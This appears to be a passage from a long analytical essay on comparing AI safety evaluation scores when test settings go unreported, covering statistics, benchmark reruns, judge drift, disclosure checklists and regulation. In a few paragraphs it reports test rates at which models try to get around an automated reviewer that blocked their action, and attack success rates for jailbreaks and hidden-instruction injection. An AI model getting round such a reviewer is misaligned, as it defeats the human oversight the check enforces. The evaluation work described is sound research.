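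If OpenAI tested both models in the same way, the comparison is still fairly reliable without a full list of settings. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, and a strict or lenient judge would have affected both figures. The main risk, even with identical settings, is that one of them suits one model better, such as a length limit that cuts off only one model's replies. That effect would have to be very large to produce a 32.5-point gap.

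The 91.5% is much less useful for comparing Astra with a model from another company. Suppose a rival reported 95% on its own jailbreak tests. The two companies would have used different requests and attacks, and probably different judges and numbers of attempts. If both published every setting, readers could see how each score came about, but they still couldn't compare the two, because the test questions differ.

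Companies choose their private test questions for their own purposes. OpenAI explains in the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model, that it built its "Production Benchmarks" from difficult conversations because its models were scoring near the maximum on older tests. It deliberately included cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The card also gives the main metric, the share of replies that don't contain disallowed content. Readers who know this can avoid mistaking the error rate for the risk in an ordinary conversation, or a lower score on the new tests for a decline from the old ones.

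## Comparing safety results when settings are unknown

Readers comparing two safety results often have only a percentage from each document and few of the settings behind either. The comparison can still be sound if the unknown settings could explain only a small part of the gap between the scores. A short calculation shows how small their effect has to be.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. One report states that version A of a model responded safely to 96% of 1,000 test items. A later report gives 93% for version B on 1,000 new items of the same kind. If the only source of error is which items happened to be in each test, the standard error of the 3-point difference is

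√(0.96 × 0.04/1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07/1,000) = 0.0102, or about 1.0 point

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z of about 2.9. Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, so version A appears to be safer.

Now suppose that each report also used undisclosed settings, which shifted its score up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of s = 3 points. Independent errors combine through their squares:

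standard error = √(1.0² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 4.4 points

This lowers z to about 0.7, so two equally safe versions could easily produce a gap this large. Even a much smaller effect would undo the result, because the difference stops being significant once s exceeds about 0.81 points. With s = 0.9, for example, the standard error is 1.6 points and z is 1.8.

Testing more items hardly helps:

| Items per report | z if items are the only source of error | z if settings add 3 points per report |
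|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 9.3 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 0.71 |

More items shrink the first term under the square root but leave the two 3² terms unchanged.

Messing showed the same effect in a simulation with real data. He took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies, and had three judge models score them under five prompt wordings. He then drew samples of matches, scored each sample with a single judge and wording, and calculated the usual 95% interval. He took the true value to be the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording, which an accurate 95% interval should contain 95% of the time. The intervals did reasonably well with samples of 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because each interval had narrowed around the average for one judge and wording.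 Intervals that allowed for differences between judges and wordings stayed at or above 95%.

If both reports in the invented example used the same settings, the effects that both versions share would cancel, but the interactions between model and settings would remain. If shared effects account for half of the 3² variance, using the same settings cuts the standard error from 4.4 to 3.2 points and raises z only to about 0.9.

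Even when two models are tested on the same harness, the choice of harness can greatly change the gap between their scores. Messing estimated this effect for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, from 17 models and six harnesses. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so it would typically shift the gap between two models on a shared harness by about 5 points (√2 × 3.5). The leaderboard's intervals count only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the harness variation, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. These are coding results, but safety scores can shift in the same way. One scaffold that Gringras tested moved two models' sycophancy scores by more than 15 points in opposite directions.

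The calculation also treats undisclosed settings as random, but developers choose them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Taking the maximum can only raise a score, so it adds a bias that averaging does not remove. Readers of the disclaimer at least know the direction of the bias. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

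### Do published scores hold up?

A sceptic could argue that 3 points is far too pessimistic. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond are good evidence for this, since none of its eight scores differed significantly from the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
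| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

The typical gap (the root mean square) is 1.7 points. If both reports contribute equally, each contributes 1.2 points. Using 1.2 instead of 3 in the invented example gives a standard error of 2.0 points and a z of 1.5. Some of the 1.7 points must be due to chance, since the test has only 198 questions and models do not always answer them the same way. The share due to settings could therefore be below 0.8 points, in which case version A's lead would remain significant. On this evidence, readers can take a developer's score on a simple multiple-choice test roughly at face value, even if the settings are missing.

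The evidence is limited because, with standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a gap had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. These standard errors are too large for this comparison because they include uncertainty about which questions are in the test, and both sides used the same questions. GPT-5's standard error is 2.2 points, but if it reflected only variation between runs, it would be 0.6 points or less with 16 runs, Epoch AI's usual number. Epoch AI's method also treats the published score as exact, which understates the uncertainty.

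Eight separate tests can also miss a small bias shared by all of them. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves (all but Mistral's), six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. Seven models are too few to establish a bias, but a shift of that size would matter in a close comparison.

Epoch AI also chose only the best model it had tested from each developer. This left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score was 10 points higher than the one Epoch AI measured. That gap is statistically significant by the study's own method (z = 3.3).

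The largest limit is that Epoch AI did not check any safety scores. GPQA Diamond needs no judge model, no attacker and no rule for what counts as a refusal. Gringras found that changing the question format and grader together moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. An s near 1 point is plausible when two developers run the same multiple-choice test, but 3 points could be too low for open-ended safety tests with different judges.

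### Safer than another model

How much an omission matters also depends on the conclusion being drawn. To conclude that model A is safer than model B, a reader needs only the correct order of their scores, so an unreported setting matters only if it could account for the whole difference between them. The most damaging omissions are settings on which the two evaluators probably differed, such as the judge, the question format, the number of attack attempts, and whether separate safeguards were running. Omitting the temperature does less harm, at least on tests like AILuminate where its effect is negligible.

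If nobody can assign a standard deviation to the effect of the settings, a reader can instead assume that settings moved each score by at most b points. In the invented example, A's lead stays significant in the worst case only if 3 − 2b is more than about 2.0, so b must be below half a point. A 20-point gap on a similar test would stay significant even if settings moved each score by up to roughly 9 points.

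### No worse than the previous version

Developers often want to show that an update has not made a model less safe. Unknown settings are more dangerous here because they make it easier to find "no significant difference". That result would not support a claim that one model is safer than another, but readers can mistake it for evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one.

Suppose the old and new versions of a model both score 96% on a 1,000-item safety test. With sampling error alone, the 95% interval for the difference is ±1.7 points, so the failure rate could have risen from 4% to 5.7%. If unknown settings add error with a standard deviation of 3 points to each report, the interval widens to ±8.5 points. To support a claim that the new version is as safe as the old one, a developer has to choose the largest acceptable decline in advance and show that the interval rules out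 a larger one.

The most important detail is whether the developer reran the old version alongside the new one. OpenAI does this in its system cards. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, it warns against generally comparing results directly with scores in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds that the comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The tables therefore compare the new model with the current version of its predecessor rather than the version OpenAI originally released and assessed.

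Changing a test can affect results as much as changing the model. An OpenAI test measures how often a model tries to get around an automated reviewer that has blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. After OpenAI slightly updated the test later in September 2026, Sol did so in 7.3%. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 4.3% on the updated test. A reader who compared Luna's score with Sol's original 5% would see a gap of 0.7 percentage points, but the gap on the updated test was 3.0 points.

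### Above or below a threshold

When a developer compares one score with a fixed threshold, none of the configuration effect cancels out. A score of 96% on 1,000 items is only 1.6 standard errors above a 95% threshold, even if sampling is the only source of error. If unknown settings contribute another 3 points of standard error, the score is 0.3 standard errors above the threshold.

Developers can avoid this problem by including the settings in the threshold. If the rule is "at least 95% with this judge, this format and ten attempts per request", those choices are part of the rule and no longer count as error. Omitting them from the report is still harmful, because outsiders cannot check that the test followed the rule.

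Many thresholds apply to dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. For these tests, the most harmful omissions are settings that might have lowered the score, such as a short output limit, low reasoning effort or a poor scaffold. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on a test of hands-on biology knowledge, against a threshold of 80% for "High" capability. The score was a consensus over 32 answers to each question, and almost any change of settings could have raised it by the 0.8 points needed to reach the threshold. The shortfall did not affect the model's classification, because it passed the thresholds on two of the other three biology tests and OpenAI treated it as High. Combining several tests in this way is safer than relying on one close result.

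Averaging different tests into a single score is not a good substitute. Gringras estimated how reliably an average over his four safety tests would distinguish between models and got 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. He concludes that developers should not base release decisions on such an average.

### Nothing disclosed, but the same harness

Two results can be comparable even if neither report gives any settings. If both evaluators used the same version of a public harness with its default settings, the prompt, answer extraction and scoring rule would all match, but readers would have no way to know this.

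The name of the harness only partly identifies the settings, because scoring rules can change between versions, as they did for MMLU in EleutherAI's harness. Epoch AI publishes its test code but describes it as the same as or extremely close to what it ran. It plans to record the exact revision for each run but doesn't yet. A harness also doesn't usually determine the reasoning effort or the provider. A large gap between two results with unknown settings is probably real, but a gap of 2 or 3 points is too small to interpret safely.

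### Everything disclosed, but different

Fully disclosing two different configurations does not make their results comparable, but it can show which system the difference favors, and that is sometimes enough to rank them. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%. A single attempt cannot succeed more often than 15 attempts, so Astra's single-attempt rate must be 8.5% or lower. If a rival's single-attempt rate on the same attacks were 12%, Astra would be the more robust system.

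The argument doesn't work in reverse. If the rival's single-attempt rate were 5%, these two figures wouldn't show which system was safer. The safeguards also complicate the comparison, since a rival tested without any might do worse because it lacked safeguards, not because of its model.

### The same settings, but a changed judge

Two safety evaluations with identical listed settings can still differ if the tool that scores the outputs has changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) documents this problem with the Perspective API, a commercial service that researchers often used to score the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Its operators retrained it from time to time, often without announcing the change.

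Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old texts with the service. In a widely used dataset scored before September 2020, the service had rated 21,744 prompts as toxic, compared with 11,676 in February 2023. They also rescored saved replies from 37 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, then about six months old. The share of toxic replies from OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. Scores for recently added models did not change. Some older entries' scores therefore reflected a stricter standard than newer ones, although every entry listed the same service and cutoff of 0.5.

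The change affected some systems more than others. UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, had a published score of 33.2% on a worst-case toxicity measure from months earlier, and rescoring cut it to 23.6%. But competing methods improved by more, so UDDIA looked worse in comparison. Correcting every old score by the same amount would not have fixed the ranking.

The Perspective API is a simple classifier that predates current judge models, but evaluators who call a judge by its product name also risk the model behind that name changing. Reporting the date of scoring would warn readers of this. Evaluators who save the replies can score them again to measure the change, as Pozzobon and colleagues did.

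### Scores near 100%

On some safety tests, current models fail so rarely that the judge's mistakes can outnumber the model's. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to a share u of items, the judge misses a share m of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe replies. Then

measured failure rate = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f

If 0.1% of a model's replies are unsafe, and the judge misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 0.2% of the safe ones, the measured unsafe rate is 0.29%. About two thirds of the recorded failures are then safe replies that the judge wrongly flagged. A model with no unsafe replies would still have a measured rate of 0.2%.

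This makes it hard to rank models near the top of the scale, but it matters less when checking whether a model meets a threshold. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in one test of hidden instructions. If the judge had missed nine out of ten real failures, the true figure would still be about 98%, well above a requirement of 95%. Astra scored 99.99% on another test, which covers attempts to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI has replaced two older tests in this area with harder ones because recent models score too close to the maximum. The harder tests leave more room for models to differ, but their scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

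### Linking old and new results

An evaluator who changes a test's settings can compare old and new scores by rerunning some of the old models under the new settings. If those models' scores all shift by the same amount, the evaluator can apply that shift to the remaining old scores. This conversion becomes less accurate the more the shift varies between models.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published unusually detailed evidence on this when it revised its measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, in minutes or hours, and fits a curve to each model's results:

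chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 to 228 tasks and a move from METR's own harness, Vivaria, to the public harness Inspect. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out the rest because they were no longer available, needed a substantially different scaffold, or were too far from the leading models to affect the trend.

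| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single conversion factor fits these models. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold in the old series and 59-fold in the new one. Comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one would give 25-fold growth. The individual estimates are very uncertain (GPT-5's new interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes), and METR notes that most new estimates lie within the old intervals. But estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 165 days in the old series and every 131 days in the new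 one.

METR also fitted a longer trend that uses old estimates for models from before 2023 and new estimates for the rest. It gave almost exactly the same doubling time as the original, 196 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because both trends use the same estimates for the earliest models.

To find out how much of the change came from the harness, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, but the other three showed no significant difference. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons in both. METR concludes that most of the revision came from the tasks and random noise, and that the harness had a smaller effect. An outsider could not have worked this out from the two published series, because the tasks and the harness changed together.

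Evaluators can link old and new results by running an old model on new tasks or new models on old tasks. In the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR said it had retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an updated task set for one chart and run the new models on the original tasks for another. Running new models on old tasks allows comparison even when an old model is no longer available, but only until the old tasks become too easy for the new models.

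Scores are easier to compare across changes to the analysis, because an evaluator can recalculate all of them from saved results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error that had made the fitted curves too flat. Correcting it in March 2026 cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier models, so it also changed the trend.

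Near the limit of what the test can measure, better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Fewer failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the estimated success rate on long tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and most reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates within its uncertainty intervals. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

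The same method has worked less well for some safety tests because the newest models never fail them. When OpenAI updated its test of whether models try to get around a blocked action, it ran GPT-6 Astra on both versions. Astra made no attempts on either, so its results give almost no information about how much harder the new version is. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better basis for comparing the versions because its failure rate was above zero on both.

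### Carrying old results forward

A developer that updates a model may want to rely on safety tests of the previous version instead of repeating all of them. OpenAI describes doing this in *Scope of testing*, part of the system card for its o1 model. It tested a near-final checkpoint, then improved the model's ability to follow formats and instructions. It judged that the earlier results still applied because the changes were incremental and the underlying base model was the same.

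That argument assumes that small changes in training produce small changes in the tested behaviour. The two GPT-4 snapshots from 2023 give reason to doubt this, since further training changed how often the model answered sensitive questions. A model that gets better at following the answer format can also score higher without any new ability, because the harness can read more of its replies. A model that scored safely below a danger threshold might then score above it.

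The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, uses a version of this argument for the most advanced models. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already passed a full assessment, and so qualify for reduced obligations, if three conditions are met. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on tests of general and dangerous abilities must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to expect a material increase in risk.

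The code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model, though it gives no number for a negligible margin. The safety margin should therefore account for unknown settings. If two tests of 1,000 questions each produce scores of about 50%, sampling error gives the difference a standard error of 2.2 points. Adding a standard error of 3 points per test for unknown settings raises it to 4.8 points. To be 95% sure that the new model was no more than 5 points better, a developer would then need it to score about 3 points lower than the reference model.

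The condition on scores is also easier to meet if the test understates the new model's ability. For example, if a developer kept an old cap on output length for consistency, the cap could cut off a more capable model's replies, as happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and make the model look weaker than its predecessor. This argument therefore requires identical settings that also let both models show what they can do.

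OpenAI used similar reasoning for GPT-6 Luna. It did not run separate tests for "Critical" biological capability, its highest level, because Luna had scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the level below. This reasoning is sound only if the easier tests rank the two models in the same order as the harder ones would, and if neither model's settings lowered its scores. Luna's lower scores on every easier test make an accidental result less likely, but they would not reveal a fault that affected all of Luna's tests, such as an effort setting that was never applied.

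## Disclosure, fixed settings and reruns as remedies

The right remedy depends partly on why settings go unreported, and there is little direct evidence about that. Gringras and Salahshoor, who ran the largest audit of papers, did not test the causes of the gaps they found.

### Why evaluators leave settings out

Some researchers consider certain settings unimportant. More than 40% of those surveyed by Cao and colleagues said this about hardware and software. Some developers withhold details as a matter of policy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". Nobody knows how many omissions these reasons explain.

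The other explanations are conjecture. Software defaults are a likely cause of underreporting, because someone who runs a public harness may never choose a temperature or an answer-extraction rule and so may not think of them as choices. For example, OpenAI's simple-evals uses a temperature of 0.5 unless the user changes it.

Lack of space is a weaker explanation for underreporting. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three most important items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their longer list and found that many needed only a few sentences. Lack of time is more plausible for model reports. Developers write them on tight commercial schedules, often from tests that several internal teams and outside evaluators ran under pressure.

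Developers may also treat their elicitation methods (the prompts, tools and other means of bringing out a model's full ability) as trade secrets. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the three reports it examined described elicitation in full. It suggests that developers may withhold the details because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers.

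The same study mentions the fear that published test material will end up in training data. That is a good reason to keep test questions private but a weak reason to withhold settings, because a model trained on the instruction "End with a letter" does not learn any answers from it. Whether to publish a judge's rubric is less clear, since a developer could train a model to satisfy it.

Safety concerns also justify omitting only details that could help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak or a question about a specific pathogen. They don't justify omitting the name of the judge model or the number of runs.

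Some omissions may be self-serving. Staufer and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to influence how evaluators report on them. The clearest documented case involves models rather than settings. According to Messing, a 2025 study found that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena before launch and that only the best score was published.

### Full disclosure

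The most direct remedy is a standard list of settings that every report must state. Several groups have proposed one:

- STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for model reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Each has a minimum for partial credit and a higher standard for full credit.
- VERSIO-AI, by Gringras and Salahshoor, has 13 items for research papers that test a named model.
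- ReproEvalCard, by Pattnayak and Bhatia, covers pipelines that search documents, call tools or chain prompts.
- Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, combines existing records automatically. The EvalEval Coalition also gives developers a checklist of what to publish.

The table compares them by setting. The VERSIO-AI column is based on its item titles and the ReproEvalCard column on its published abstract, so a dash in either column means only that the titles or abstract do not name the setting.

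| Setting | STREAM | VERSIO-AI | ReproEvalCard | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes, and whether it matches the released one | Exact identifier | – | Model name and system ID |
| Active safeguards | Yes | – | – | – |
| Prompt | Description; examples if possible for full credit | Prompting strategy | Prompts | Prompts |
| Answer format and scoring | Format, and scoring details for full credit | – | – | Exact metric |
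| Judge model | Name, modifications, instructions and any check against other graders | – | Judge configuration | Shown if recorded, but not required |
| Temperature | For full credit | Sampling parameters | – | Yes |
| Output limit | For full credit | – | – | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Only as part of resource limits | On or off, and effort | – | Only if the record mentions reasoning |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes | Yes | Intermediate traces | Plan and limits for agents |
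| Repeated runs | Margin of error; number of runs for full credit | Number per question | Randomness controls | Random seeds |
| Test date | – | Yes | – | Date of the source document |

STREAM suits safety results best, because it covers active safeguards and has the most detailed requirements for the judge. It was written for chemistry and biology, with the expectation that others could easily extend it to areas such as cybersecurity. It also requires the details to appear in the model report itself. Readers would then not have to search appendices and other papers, as Dhar and colleagues did for OLMo 2, but a report can fail a criterion even when the information is public elsewhere.

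The shortest form of the VERSIO-AI checklist is less useful for safety papers. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject papers that omit the exact model version, the kind of capability claim or whether reasoning was on. A separate specification for the same checklist lists the model version and test date instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two. Journals following either list would not reject a safety paper for failing to name its judge.

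The main objection to disclosure is that readers can mistake a complete report for a sound evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed. Gringras could have listed every intended setting for his BBQ test of agent frameworks and still reported severe bias that came from the missing answer options. Disclosure would help a reader find such an error only if it included the exact text the model received.

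Evaluators may also leave the forms blank. Reuel and colleagues point out that filling in forms by hand duplicates work and that such forms have had little uptake. They propose collecting the settings from files that the harness already produces. Another option is to make the forms compulsory, as many machine-learning conferences have done with checklists on models, data and code. Voluntary disclosure looks less promising. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index over its past two releases, although that index covers much more than evaluation settings.

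Even honest and complete disclosure doesn't make two scores comparable if the settings differ.

### Fixed settings

Evaluators can avoid that problem by agreeing on the settings in advance. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard called *OLMES* for ten multiple-choice tests. It fixes the prompt layout, the five solved examples and the way the harness compares option probabilities. A paper that follows it can describe most of its configuration by naming OLMES.

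A single setup can understate some models' performance. On ARC Challenge, for example, showing the answer options together helped Mistral-7B but hurt Falcon-7B. OLMES tests each model both ways and keeps the higher score, so that neither loses points for a format it handles badly.

This solution is harder to apply to agents, because there are far more than two plausible scaffolds. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which tools, scaffolds and written reasoning could each raise a model's score enough to rival a much larger model's. A test that uses a fixed scaffold without those aids could therefore miss a dangerous ability. Developers can publish two scores, one from a standard scaffold to allow comparison between models and one from their best setup to show more of what the model can do. ARC Prize already does this for ARC-AGI-3.

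OLMES also has no rules for judges, safeguards or attack attempts, because its tests don't involve them. A version for safety tests would have to standardize all three, as HarmBench did with output length.

### Reporting a range over several settings

Where there is no agreed setup, an evaluator can use several reasonable ones and report how much the score varies. Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive, so Messing recommends a small pilot study first. The evaluator runs a few questions under several judges, wordings and temperatures, estimates how much each contributes to the variance, and then spends the rest of the budget on the largest contributors. In simplified form, with N items, V wordings and M judges,

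variance of the average = (item variance)/N + (judge variance)/M + (item–judge variance)/(N × M) + (wording–judge variance)/(V × M) + further terms

Adding judges shrinks every variance term that involves the judge (M). In Messing's study of AILuminate, those terms made up about 73% of the variance with three judges. With one judge, they would be three times as large, making the total variance about 2.5 times as large (3 × 0.73 + 0.27) and the standard error about 57% larger.

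A modest version of this remedy offers better value than the full design, since three judges and three wordings gave most of the gain at less than a tenth of the cost. Messing estimates that testing fewer items with more judges would reduce the standard error by 9% on the same budget. Beyond about 1,000 requests, extra spending brought little improvement.

The pilot matters because the best use of the budget differs between tests. On MMLU, which has no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions until they ran out and only then vary the prompt. With larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using one prompt throughout.

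Averaging over settings also reduces the gain from publishing only the best of many attempts. Messing simulated a developer who enters 27 equally good variants on Chatbot Arena and publishes the top score. With one judge and one prompt wording, luck alone would add 56 points on Elo, the site's rating scale. With three judges and five wordings, it would add 32 points.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which settings belong in the range. Messing tried five prompt wordings on MMLU but excluded one because it did not tell the model to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off. Without that version, prompt wording accounts for 2.7% of the variance. Including it and marking the cut-off replies as wrong would raise the share to 70%. The exclusion is sensible, but an evaluator could widen or narrow the range on purpose by choosing which wordings to include.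 Evaluators should therefore list the settings they tried and rejected.

An average over several judges can be precise but wrong. If every judge overlooks the same kind of harmful reply, only a check against human labels will reveal it. Publishing each judge's score beside the average lets readers compare that score with other results from the same judge.

### Reruns by an independent party

An outsider who reruns a test can find effects that disclosure alone would not reveal. In its report on o3, OpenAI listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires the model to select every correct answer. O3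 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier version may have been near its practical ceiling. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. But knowing OpenAI's format would not have let a reader work out that o3 was 9 points ahead on the harder version.

The main obstacle to reruns is access. Anyone can rerun GPQA Diamond on a public model, as Epoch AI did, but safety tests often use private questions, unreleased models or versions without the usual safeguards, so even a detailed report may not let an outsider repeat them. The developer has to grant access, and can then influence who does the work, for how long and with which version. Staufer and colleagues therefore want reports to state how evaluators were selected and paid, and what access they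 had.

A rerun that copies the original settings will also copy any mistake in them. An evaluator with enough time should run the test once with the developer's settings and once with independently chosen ones. If the first rerun matches the published score and the second does not, the settings probably explain the difference. If the first rerun does not match, something is missing from the record or one of the runs went wrong. The evaluator has to do both reruns while the model is still available.

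### Confidential disclosure

Developers can share hazardous details without publishing them. Under STREAM, a developer may leave a sensitive detail out of the public report and still meet the criterion if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement for the report. Developers can also redact part of a document. For example, a sample question with the pathogen's name removed can still show how difficult a test is.

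Keeping some details confidential largely answers the objection that full disclosure would help attackers. It could also protect trade secrets, though a developer might then call almost any setting commercially sensitive. To prevent this, evaluators could limit confidentiality to specific items, such as jailbreak methods and hazardous questions, and publish the judge's name, the output limit and the number of attempts.

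A statement that the developer followed good practice still gives public readers a conclusion without the evidence for it. They cannot tell whether the output limit was 2,000 tokens or 32,000, and they cannot adjust the result if someone later shows that the judge was too lenient. They also have to trust that the independent party was competent and free to object.

They also cannot compare the result with another company's unless the same party has seen both sets of settings. That party could at least publish whether the two tests were similar enough to compare, without revealing the details of either.

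### What official texts require

Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks, including company policies and regulations, and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. Official bodies have since published more on evaluation, but none of the main texts requires developers to publish a standard list of settings.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to planning, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. Its recommendations are voluntary, so a developer that doesn't report its evaluation settings breaks no rule.

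NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 report on statistics, helps evaluators calculate a margin of error, but they still need to state which judge or scaffold produced the score.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to use strong elicitation methods and to send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary need not include the evaluation settings.

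California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public. The law does not list any prompts, judges, output limits or other settings that the summaries must include.

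New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the news site The Paypers, reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty specifically requires developers to list their evaluation settings.

A developer can therefore comply with both state laws and still publish a safety score that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

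### The shortest useful list

A complete rerun requires every setting, and these are best recorded in a public code repository or an automatic log. The list below contains only the settings that a reader most needs to interpret a safety score, judged by how much they have changed results in experiments.

The list narrowly excludes temperature because its largest effects were in small models on a 30-question test, and there is little evidence of its effect on safety scores. The exact prompt wording, random seed and hardware also matter less for most large models on large tests. A report on a small downloadable model should add the prompt template and any few-shot examples, and a report on a very small test should add the number of runs.

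| Setting to state | Invented example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot and active safeguards | 1 September 2026 snapshot, with separate content filters off | GPT-4 answered far fewer sensitive questions in its June 2023 snapshot than in its March one |
| Question format | Open-ended requests | Open-ended versions gave higher scores on all three of Gringras's safety tests, although the grader changed too |
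| Grader, its version and its instructions | Judge model's 1 August 2026 snapshot, with the rubric in an appendix; blank replies excluded | The choice of judge was the largest source of variance on AILuminate |
| Attempts per request and how they combine | Ten attempts, with one success enough | Each extra attempt gives an attack another chance to succeed |
| Output limit and reasoning effort | 8,192 tokens, high effort | A short limit can cut off harmful text, and low effort can hide a dangerous ability |
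| Scaffold and tools, even if there are none | No scaffold or tools | One scaffold moved two models' sycophancy scores a long way in opposite directions |
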